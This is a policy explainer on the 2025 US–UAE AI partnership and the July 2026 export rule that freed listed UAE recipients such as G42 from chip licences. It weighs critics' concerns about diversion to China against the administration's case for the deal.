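# Does the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership weaken American export controls? The criticism and the replies

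## What did the two countries agree, and what do the export rules now allow?

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework for cooperation on artificial intelligence, in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The UAE is to buy large numbers of American AI chips, host a data-centre campus for American companies to use, and invest in data centres in the United States. American rules require a government licence to ship such chips to many countries, which in 2025 included the UAE. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department lifted that requirement for listed recipients in the UAE. Critics think this opened a gap in the controls that keep advanced chips from China. The administration and its supporters think it brought a rich and useful partner onto American technology at an acceptable risk.

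### Why the chips needed a licence

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of civilian goods and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since October 2022, BIS has tightened the rules on advanced computing items, the EAR's term for powerful AI chips and the servers that contain them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the purpose is to limit the amount of compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models) that Chinese companies can get. BIS says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that a hostile state with enough compute could train models that help it with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage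 or disinformation.

A control aimed at China also has to cover other countries, since a buyer elsewhere could pass the chips on. The EAR do this through country groups, which determine how freely goods can be exported to each country. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The UAE was in D:3, which covers countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons, and in D:4, which covers countries of concern for missiles. BIS required a licence for chips going to destinations in D:1 (a national-security list), D:4 and D:5. The UAE's chip purchases therefore needed a licence because it was in D:4.

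The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have added a second layer of controls. It set out a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers, and it controlled the weights of some AI models (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains that the tiers would have restricted the UAE's access to chips. In May 2025, on the eve of President Trump's trip to the Gulf, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it had never enforced. It formally removed most of the rule's text from the regulations only in November 2026. The announcement spared the UAE the new restrictions, but every sale still needed a licence under the existing rules.

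### The terms of May 2025

The agreement centres on a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of capacity, the largest outside the United States, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Work started on the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, which the Emirati firm G42 is developing with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The department's commercial argument was that American cloud companies could serve nearly half of the world's people from the UAE without much delay, because those people live within 3,200 km of it.

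G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the whole campus. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, according to Bridgemena's *NVIDIA, OpenAI and UAE Partner to Build One of the World's Largest*. That makes it hard to separate the company from the state. Much of the suspicion of G42 in Washington comes from its past dealings with Chinese firms. Core42 is G42's cloud unit. MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, also has links to Sheikh Tahnoon.

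The UAE committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion". Diversion occurs when controlled goods, or the use of them, pass to someone the rules exclude. The two governments also said they would work together on know-your-customer checks, and reserved the campus's compute for "approved cloud service providers" and American hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run very large cloud data centres).

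Both countries were to receive investment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) refers to the UAE's commitment in the framework to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. The UAE reaffirmed that commitment in July 2026.

The best-known term, the number of chips, comes from press reports. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), a Bloomberg report, cited unnamed people who said the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year to 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. Over three years, that would be 1.5 million chips, including 300,000 for G42. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* mentions a possible extension to 2030.

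The number at least fits the size of the campus. Just Security estimates that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, and at that rate 5 gigawatts would take about 1.75 million. But Bloomberg's sources were describing a deal still under negotiation. Neither the July 2026 rule nor its press release gives a quota, a split between G42 and the American companies, or a sum or timetable for the matching investment. Because the ceiling is known only from press reports, nobody outside the two governments can check exports against it.

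### Slow deliveries

The first licences came in October 2025, and none was for G42, according to The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025), which cited Bloomberg. The Commerce Department did not disclose how many chips the licences covered.

In November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42, about a third of the company's reported annual quota. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that this was enough for the first phase of the campus. According to Just Security, the department approved the sale only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, and it attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

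Delivery took longer still. In May 2026 the ambassador confirmed that a first batch of Nvidia chips had arrived and that more were on the way, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. He is not reported to have said how many. The embassy still expected the first 200 megawatts of the campus to be ready in 2026, despite the war with Iran. The first batch was all G42 had received under the approval before the rules changed in July, so G42 had only a short record of handling chips under the partnership when BIS decided that the company no longer needed a licence for them.

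### The July 2026 rule

The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS issued it as a final rule without first asking for public comment, as export-control law permits. As reasons for the rule, BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its help during Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran) and its commitment to preventing diversion.

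BIS moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, a favoured group that includes America's traditional allies in Europe and Asia. The change makes it easier to export military equipment, commercial satellites and spacecraft, as well as AI technology (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Reuters, 2026). Much of that trade can now use License Exception STA (Strategic Trade Authorization), which lets exporters send listed sensitive goods to trusted recipients without an individual licence. BIS also dropped restrictions on support for the UAE's drone programmes.

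For chips, BIS was enforcing its licence requirement for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 but not for those in A:5, so the move alone would have freed most buyers in the UAE from the requirement. The exceptions would have been companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, which need a licence wherever they are. BIS prevented this by keeping the requirement for the UAE by name. An exporter still needs a licence to send advanced computing items there unless the ultimate consignee (the party that finally takes delivery) and all the end users are on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. For the UAE, STA is also open only to recipients on that list. Just Security writes that the UAE has joined "the same favored category as longstanding NATO allies". The category is the same, but the UAE's access is more limited, because BIS does not put either of these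 restrictions on an ally such as Germany.

Three kinds of recipient are on the list:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. They can receive chips without a licence and can use STA in full. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not count as agencies.
- **G42 and Core42.** They can receive chips without a licence but cannot use STA.
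- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They get both. BIS's reason for including STA was practical, since a company building a data centre may want to bring in controlled security equipment such as thermal cameras.

MGX is not on the list, but BIS says in one sentence of the rule that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for the export of semiconductors and servers to the UAE. Exporters still have to apply, but they can probably expect approval. The sentence drew attention at once because MGX had used a cryptocurrency linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment, as the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) noted.

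Other companies can ask to join the list, which looks short now but could be much longer within a few months. The applicant requests an advisory opinion from BIS, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the applicant. Each decision is made case by case and takes into account American security and foreign-policy interests and the company's compliance record. The rule gives the Defense Department no part in the decision.

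The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027, "absent subsequent notice by BIS". The date is tied to a plan for both to become US companies, but the Federal Register text is not quite consistent about how. In the explanatory part, BIS says that if the two firms have not become American by then, they will have to apply through the 30-day procedure to keep their status. The note attached to the list omits that condition, and under its wording the approval lapses unless BIS acts, even if the firms have become American. Neither passage would require them to give up chips they had already received.

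Everyone on the list is still subject to the rest of the EAR, including Part 744, which restricts exports for particular uses and to particular users. In November 2026 BIS added to that part a control on data centres that sell large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China. Together, the two rules mean that G42 needs no licence to receive chips for its own use, but a licence is required for chips meant for such customers.

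### One server, three buyers

Suppose an American exporter has three identical servers, each full of Blackwell chips, and three customers in the UAE.

If G42 orders a server for its own data centre, the exporter can ship it without a licence. If the order arrives on 7 April 2027 and BIS has not acted by then, the exporter will need a licence for the same server. Microsoft's Emirati subsidiary can also receive one without a licence, with no end date, and the exporter can send it thermal cameras for the perimeter under STA. For a Dubai software firm that is not on the list, the exporter has to apply for a licence and wait, as before July 2026. The firm cannot avoid this by having G42 take delivery and hand over the server, because every end user has to be on the list and the licence requirement also covers transfers inside the country.

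| Recipient in the UAE | AI servers | Other goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | No licence | Yes | None |
| G42 or Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS acts |
| Microsoft subsidiary | No licence | Yes | None |
| MGX | Licence, with favourable review | No | Does not apply |
| Unlisted Dubai firm | Licence | No | Does not apply |

The UAE as a whole is therefore not "licence-free", because most Emirati companies that want AI chips still need a licence. The phrase is much closer to the truth if we count chips instead of companies, because the quota described in press reports divided the entire supply between G42 and American companies building in the UAE, and G42 and the largest American cloud companies are all on the list. The rule sets no limit on how many chips these companies can receive, and Just Security observes that new shipments no longer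 carry the security conditions that the Commerce Department had attached to earlier ones. BIS expects the rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but a single approval can cover many chips. The approval of November 2025 covered up to 35,000 for one company.

The rule's critics include Senator Elizabeth Warren, other Democratic lawmakers, China hawks and some think-tank analysts. Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule. The critics object that the chips or their computing power could end up serving China, that Washington gave up leverage for little in return, and that the Gulf is the wrong place for computing on this scale. The administration and its Emirati partners defend the rule. One of those partners, Al Kaissi, now chief executive of Core42, argues in Combs (2026), *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*,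 that the change makes AI more secure and that some commentary on it has been "inaccurate".

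## Could the chips, or their computing power, end up serving China?

China could benefit from American chips in the UAE in three ways. Smugglers could ship servers on to China. A Chinese company could rent the servers over the internet, which BIS calls remote access. Or an Emirati company that works closely with American ones could pass on what it learns from them. These routes require different safeguards, though critics tend to call them all a "backdoor". A measure that stops smuggling may do nothing to prevent a customer in Shanghai from renting the servers.

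Members of both parties raised the concern within days of the agreement. On 19 May 2025 eight Democratic senators, including Warren and Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, wrote to Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis*, they argued that the Gulf deals lacked guardrails against diversion to China, and they saw the deals, coming just after BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, as "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on China, did not reject a deal outright. According to The Hill's *Trump walks 'geopolitical tightrope' in AI race* (2025), he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "actively seeking indirect access to our top tech" and that he wanted safeguards in place before any further agreements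 with G42.

Lutnick replied that the agreement had "strong security guarantees". The public has learned little about them. In an August 2026 letter, House Democrats Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks were still asking him for the text of any agreement with the UAE on diversion (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

### Smuggling the hardware

To get servers from Abu Dhabi to China, a smuggler has to take them out of a working data centre or order them through a company that hides the real buyer. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions, had used a shell company in this way to get AI chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

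Both methods would break American export rules, which require a licence to move chips to an unlisted firm or on to China. Smugglers would ignore that requirement, so the real safeguard is the chance of detection.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, thought somebody would notice if chips were diverted. He told reporters in May 2025 that a Grace Blackwell system weighs "nearly two tons" and that buyers watch themselves carefully because they want to keep buying. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that security agreements and a "trust-but-verify" approach could easily deal with diversion. This is a good argument for a large, known site. A Grace Blackwell rack holds 72 chips, so the 35,000 that the Commerce Department approved for G42 would fill fewer than 500 racks, which an inspector could count in a day. Even the reported ceiling of 500,000 chips a year would fill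 only about 7,000 racks.

Size has not stopped smugglers elsewhere, though. Huang also said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but this claim has not held up. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress, BIS head Kessler (2026) described an indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert whole servers through Southeast Asia. BIS's head of enforcement, David Peters, told lawmakers that "yes, there is chip smuggling", according to the Lokmat Times.

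The UAE has a poor reputation for enforcing trade restrictions. In a letter to Lutnick of 5 August 2026, Warren calls it a leading hub for transshipment (sending goods through a third country on the way to their real destination), with a long history of illicit diversion to the Middle East and China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Biden administration officials accused the UAE of letting Russia get around sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine. BIS acknowledges the problem in the Federal Register, saying it works with the Emirati authorities to stop illicit procurement networks from exploiting the country's ports and transport links.

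None of this is a documented case of AI chips being smuggled to China through the UAE. Warren and the House Democrats cite no such case, and Kessler's example was in Southeast Asia. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence in the UAE's favour, because G42 did not receive its first chips under the partnership until May 2026 and successful smuggling leaves no public record.

In November 2026, BIS extended its licence requirement for chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Lutnick had judged those countries to carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Defenders might also point out that the UAE was not among them. But BIS had no need to add the UAE because it already required a licence for most buyers there, so the omission doesn't show how risky BIS thinks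 the country is.

Verification is the weak part of Sacks's formula. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who can check that servers are where they should be. But four days after the July 2026 rule took effect, Kessler told Congress that his enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and had more cases than they could handle. BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad worldwide, and he was asking for funding to have 65. Some former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). Inspections are also harder without the reporting requirements that came with G42's earlier licences.

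Smugglers' motives have also changed, because the administration now allows sales of the H200, a less powerful Nvidia chip, to China. According to Legis1 (2026), BIS had approved licences worth roughly $10 billion by July 2026, though few chips had shipped. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a prominent critic of those sales, told The National (2026) that it was "hard to see how Commerce could approve these sales" to companies with ties to Chinese security services. His remark appeared in an article about G42, but it seems to be about the Chinese buyers of H200s. If those buyers can get H200s legally, a smuggler's reason to target the UAE would be its Blackwell chips.

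### Renting the chips from China

Egan worries more about cloud access than about smuggling, since China does not need to own chips to train models on them. The customer needs an account, a means of payment and, if its own name would cause trouble, a shell company. Because no hardware crosses a border, counting the servers or checking their location would not reveal this use, and Huang's argument about their weight does not address it.

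Before July 2026, the US relied heavily on export licences to limit China's use of the chips and their computing power. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes the Biden administration as offering the UAE compute "with strings attached". Those strings were licence conditions, which the Trump administration has also used. In its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, also in the Federal Register, BIS requires the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must list any remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or who have a parent company there.

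Just Security concludes that the July rule removed the limits on Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE, because those limits came from licences that no longer apply. Export licences are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the terms of G42's licences. For chips shipped after 10 July, though, the reasoning is hard to fault, because BIS cannot attach conditions to a licence that the exporter does not need.

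BIS partly answered this question in the rule, which said that a place on the approved list "does not overcome" the controls in Part 744. In July 2026, however, those controls were aimed mainly at dangerous uses and at named or military users. BIS had warned in May 2025 about foreign companies that train AI models for Chinese parties when the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Such a company could be added to the Entity List, the US blacklist for exports, even if it had broken no export rule, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. These measures were not mainly aimed at a Chinese internet company that wanted to train a commercial chatbot in Abu Dhabi.

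Guidance from May 2026 restricts who can receive the hardware but does not close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced computing items to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is. BIS had introduced that requirement in November 2023, and some exporters had wondered whether it still applied after the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A law-firm note on Mondaq (2026) lists the UAE among the places where the requirement matters. An exporter therefore needs a licence to send a server to a Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary. But if the same subsidiary rents time on a server that belongs to G42, nobody exports anything to it, and the guidance does not mention renting.

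The guidance also has an exception, which annoyed Republicans, for "bona fide" data-centre operators who otherwise comply with the EAR. They may keep using the chips they have until BIS tells them otherwise. At the July hearing Representative Bill Huizenga pressed Kessler on whether this let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China welcomed the guidance as "a critical step", but wrote to Kessler that BIS still had to make chipmakers vet their customers properly.

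In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that directly addresses renting computing power. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS would hardly have needed a new rule if Part 744 and the May guidance had already prevented this. The new control covers data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explain, and G42 is not exempt despite its place on the approved list.

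Just Security's claim was therefore largely right in July but is now out of date. From 10 July to 19 November, G42 could receive new chips without a licence, and no American rule clearly stopped it from renting them to an ordinary Chinese company. There is no public report that it did.

The November rule leaves some room for evasion. A customer could stay below whatever counts as "significant", or split its orders among several firms. Data centres now have to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership, but a well-designed shell company can hide it. Egan argued in 2025 that such checks are harder to guarantee once the United States hands them to another country. Most of the reported quota would go to American cloud companies, and Washington can enforce its rules against them more easily than against G42. G42's own share, which press reports put at one-fifth, is therefore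 the harder problem.

G42's answer is a compliance system for its licensed chips called the Regulated Technology Environment, which it says it built under Commerce Department guidelines (Inc. Arabia). G42 had already claimed "gold-standard" protection against diversion in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). In March 2026 the State Department acknowledged that the system was operational and said G42 and its American partners were "exploring" an addition called a common operating picture (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). The UAE Embassy has since written as if the addition were in use, giving American partners "continuous, verifiable visibility" over the chips.

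The promised controls exist in practice. Georgia Adamson of the think tank CSIS, who visited a data centre in the UAE, called the controls there robust in many ways and noted that many such sites do not let Chinese nationals in. Keeping them out helps prevent theft and spying, but it does not stop customers from using the chips remotely. To detect that, the American partners would need to see who is using the chips as well as where the chips are, and the embassy's description covers only the chips. It is also unclear whether G42 has to keep the system running now that it needs no licence. The July rule does not require it to, although BIS considers a company's compliance record when deciding whether to approve the company.

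### Know-how, and G42's record with Chinese firms

Know-how is the hardest of the three to police. An engineer who has worked alongside Microsoft or OpenAI could take methods to a Chinese partner, or G42 could sell software that draws on what it has learned. The EAR cover some technology and software as well as goods, so an American company may need a licence to share a controlled design with G42, and G42 may need one to pass it on. Plenty of useful knowledge falls outside those controls, and for that knowledge Washington has to rely on G42's word, its contracts with American partners and whatever American intelligence can find out.

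That is why G42's past links to China matter. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that G42 used Huawei equipment and held stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that these links worried American intelligence agencies. The Biden administration held up Microsoft's investment in G42 until G42 made concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment from its networks.

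The most serious allegation came out in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that American intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had transferred technology to Huawei. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that China had used the technology, which included software to optimise missile flight, to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. American officials believed the improvements would give Chinese fighters more time to target American ones in a war over Taiwan. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* notes, citing the original report, that it was unclear whether G42 knew the Chinese military would use the technology, and that the UAE may not have broken any law. Neither Middle East Eye nor FDD reports a response from G42.

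FDD called the report unconfirmed but still wanted the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. If the report is accurate, know-how passed from G42 to the Chinese military through a commercial partner. But the transfer took place before the Microsoft deal, and neither account says that the software was American or that AI chips were involved. The episode is a good reason to doubt G42's judgement about its partners, at least in 2022, but much weaker evidence about whether servers would stay in Abu Dhabi.

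Warren also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the United States had intercepted communications about China's hopes of using its relationship with G42 to steal American technology and AI algorithms. China could do this with or without the company's knowledge. A document on the Senate Banking Committee's website says that the American intelligence community has "raised the alarm" about G42 and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, who gave up his American citizenship.

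The administration's answer is that G42 has changed. According to a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42's ties to China had been cut "to the best of his knowledge". He said that the government had done "very thorough due diligence" and that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" when Washington raised concerns. This is the only official reply that directly addresses the know-how problem. It may well be right, though selling shares and removing equipment does not end working relationships, and Helberg's wording does not rule out ties he did not know about. The House Democrats complained in August that the Commerce Department had given no evidence that the UAE had fully ended its AI cooperation with China.

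Al Kaissi of Core42 argued at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2026 that the rule strengthens AI security, Combs reported. The argument has some merit if closer ties with American firms give G42 more to lose from a breach. That incentive would apply to smuggling and renting as well as to know-how. But the assurance comes from the company under suspicion, and critics want evidence that does not depend on G42.

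### Relying on Emirati export controls

American officials cannot watch every warehouse and customer account in the UAE, so they depend on the Emirati government to enforce its own rules. Warren objects to the country's promotion to group A:5 mainly because she believes it has not earned that trust. Four international groups coordinate export controls: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (for conventional arms and dual-use goods). According to Warren, the UAE is the only country in A:5 that belongs to none of them, and it has not tried to join.

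BIS replies in the Federal Register that the UAE is "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade and is committed to effective export controls. Regional leadership is a weaker credential than membership, since a country can lead its region without meeting the standard of the other A:5 countries. But the objection is stronger against the military and space equipment that the rule also freed up than against AI chips. The four groups were set up to control weapons and the goods used to make them, and the American limits on AI chips go well beyond their shared lists. Membership would show that the UAE runs a serious control system, but it would not oblige G42 to turn away a Chinese cloud customer. BIS seems to have had doubts too, because it kept the licence requirement for every Emirati company it had not approved by name.

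Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, published in July 2026, reports that the administration ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department when it gave the UAE its new access. Its sources were three former officials with knowledge of the staff reports and two other people familiar with the matter. Warren, citing the article, says that the staff recommended against the change and warned that the technology could reach China. Five sources are a fair basis for believing that the warnings exist, but not for judging how sound they were. The staff may have had new intelligence about G42 or may have been repeating the concerns of 2022.

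Warren asked Lutnick for copies of any analysis of the UAE's history of transshipment, and of the risk that entities linked to China's military or intelligence agencies could use G42's chips. She also asked whether the Defense, State and Energy Departments had taken part, and raised the Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company as a possible reason for the decision. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked what the UAE had changed in its conduct, including towards China, to persuade the Commerce Department that it no longer posed a risk, and requested an answer by 2 September.

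## What did the United States give up, and what did it get in return?

Some critics think the July 2026 rule was a bad deal for the United States. The UAE badly wanted American chips, so Washington could have kept asking for concessions, and these critics believe the rule gave away most of that leverage.

### Licences as leverage

The chips that G42 wants come mainly from American designers such as Nvidia and AMD. Factories in Taiwan make most of them, but the EAR still apply, so a seller cannot avoid the rules by shipping from Asia. As long as every shipment needs a licence, BIS can refuse or delay it, or negotiate conditions. The buyer also has to apply again when its chips become outdated in a few years, and BIS can then check whether it kept its earlier promises. A standing exemption ends these regular negotiations.

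G42's history suggests that the method worked, at least in part. G42 gave up Huawei equipment for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft, which also received a board seat and the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

The November 2025 approval covered far fewer chips than the 100,000 a year G42 had sought, and reportedly came with the investment demands and security conditions described earlier. When G42 announced the approval, it said its compliance system would govern the chips, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised to "continue to match in the U.S." whatever the company built at home. By February 2026, with most of the chips still to come, G42 had also agreed to build the common operating picture. Helberg told Congress that this would let American officials confirm that nobody was using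 G42's clusters in violation of export rules.

We should be careful with this record because outsiders know the licence conditions only from press reports and from what G42 chose to announce. The Commerce Department seems to have used some of its leverage to secure investment, which does nothing to keep chips away from China. The delays also annoyed Emirati leaders, who were voicing "growing frustrations" by the summer of 2026.

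That last detail comes from the Just Security article by Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, which makes the fullest case that Washington got too little in return. They describe control over compute as potentially one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets in the coming years. They write that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in exchange for looser controls and "offered no visible concessions on its relationship with China or Russia". The two governments could have agreed to something in private. But an administration under attack for the rule had every reason to announce a new security promise, and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced only that the UAE had reaffirmed its old investment commitments and was committed to preventing diversion.

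Washington can still stop sales. *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, points out that BIS has to approve recipients by name. BIS wrote the list without public comment and could remove G42 the same way, but doing so would be politically difficult. Under licensing, an official could hold up an application for a month and ask for better records, and hardly anyone would notice. To get the same result now, BIS would have to publicly threaten to demote a wartime partner, probably over the protests of American companies with half-built data centres. That threat is credible in a crisis but poorly suited to getting better records.

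### What the administration counts in return

The UAE's help in the war with Iran is the clearest benefit the United States has received. According to the Wall Street Journal's summary, carried by Libnanews (2026), the UAE conducted dozens of airstrikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and kept oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which also draws on the Journal, reports that Emirati officials had lobbied for chips for years and went directly to the White House after the war began.

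This help was valuable, and allies who see it rewarded may be more willing to help next time. But the UAE had already given it, so the United States got no new promise in return for the rule. The help is also weak evidence that the UAE would keep chips secure. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE had been "a great partner with Iran", but that this did not show it could keep a data centre secure.

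The investment figure is much less certain. BIS writes in the Federal Register that Emirati direct investment in the United States is "valued at over $1 trillion", which sounds like money already spent, but Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) describes it as a pledge. The published pledge is $1.4 trillion, more than twice the UAE's annual economic output. The UAE's foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, told Bloomberg in July that the country was ahead of schedule, but that does not show how much has arrived. The UAE made the pledge in early 2025, before the chip agreement, and its funds would have invested something in America anyway, so it is hard to see the whole sum as payment for a rule issued in July 2026.

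The promise to match investment in American data centres is closer to a real exchange, because it is part of the chip agreement itself. But it is still a promise, and G42 can now receive chips whether or not the investment is made, at least until April 2027.

BIS also cites the UAE's own export controls, but it does not point to any new law or practice that the UAE adopted in exchange for the July rule. The controls are better understood as a reason to trust the UAE than as something the United States got in return.

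The administration does not regard selling chips as a concession. Helberg told Congress that the United States wants to export them. Sales bring revenue to American companies, as Freifeld notes, and the eight companies on the approved list can now fill their Emirati data centres without waiting for licences. If the aim is to sell as much as possible to friendly countries, a licence requirement is mainly an obstacle. This is a reasonable argument for approving sales quickly, but a weaker one for dropping the conditions, since the approval of November 2025 both allowed a large sale and imposed security requirements.

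### Would an American G42 change the bargain?

The best evidence that Washington kept some leverage is that the approval for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027. Emirati officials have reportedly said that G42 will become a US company, owned mostly by American investors. That would give the United States much more than another compliance promise.

BIS does not define "U.S. companies" in the rule. G42 could set up a parent company in Delaware and remain almost entirely Emirati-owned, or sell most of its shares to Americans and keep its headquarters in Abu Dhabi. The reported promise covers both nationality and ownership, but the published rule does not mention a majority stake.

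An American parent company would be subject to American courts, regulators and congressional subpoenas. It would have to obey US sanctions, and the EAR would restrict some kinds of help it could give to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence, even when no American goods were involved. American majority owners could replace the management and insist on audits. At present, if G42 refused to hand over its customer records, the US government's main remedy would be to cut off its chips, but if G42 had an American parent, the government could also go to court.

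The servers would still be in Abu Dhabi, though, in data centres run by local subsidiaries under Emirati law and staffed by many of the same engineers. Sheikh Tahnoon could remain chairman or keep a large minority stake, depending on the terms, and he would still be the UAE's national security adviser. A shareholder in New York would be no better at spotting a Chinese customer behind a shell company. Ownership would make it easier to punish G42 for a breach, but detecting one would still depend on monitoring.

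G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. In early September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company was exploring ways to raise billions of dollars from investors, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026). Bloomberg then reported that executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The options included setting up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's sources said nobody had made a final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions. No deal has become public since, and by early December the deadline was only four months away.

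TNW argues that American ownership would turn "a licence into a property right", because it is the only arrangement that G42 would not have to renew. That goes too far, since BIS could reimpose a licence requirement on an American company's shipments to the UAE. But TNW is right that G42 would gain from not having to renew, because it is hard to finance a data centre for ten years on a nine-month permission.

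The expiry gives BIS another chance to bargain. Before renewing the approval, it could ask for continuous monitoring or for proof that old Chinese partnerships have ended. But the rule does not require BIS to ask for either, and its only stated test is whether the two firms have become American. The deadline also does not apply to the American companies, which would receive most of the chips under the reported quota.

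### The precedent for Saudi Arabia and Israel

In November 2025 Washington treated the UAE and Saudi Arabia alike. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) notes that Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, received the same approval as G42, for up to 35,000 chips, and presents the decision as a regulatory precedent. The July rule ended that equal treatment. Leber and his co-authors doubt that Washington can keep favouring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel, and expect both countries to ask for a similar arrangement.

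Saudi Arabia and Israel would be asking for different things. Saudi Arabia needs licences for AI chips, and Humain has spoken of 600,000 of them over three years, so an exemption would be worth a great deal to the country. Israel is in group A:6, another EAR list, and when BIS issued the July rule it was not enforcing the chip licence requirement for countries in that group. But Israel lacks the A:5 status that makes military and other sensitive goods easier to buy.

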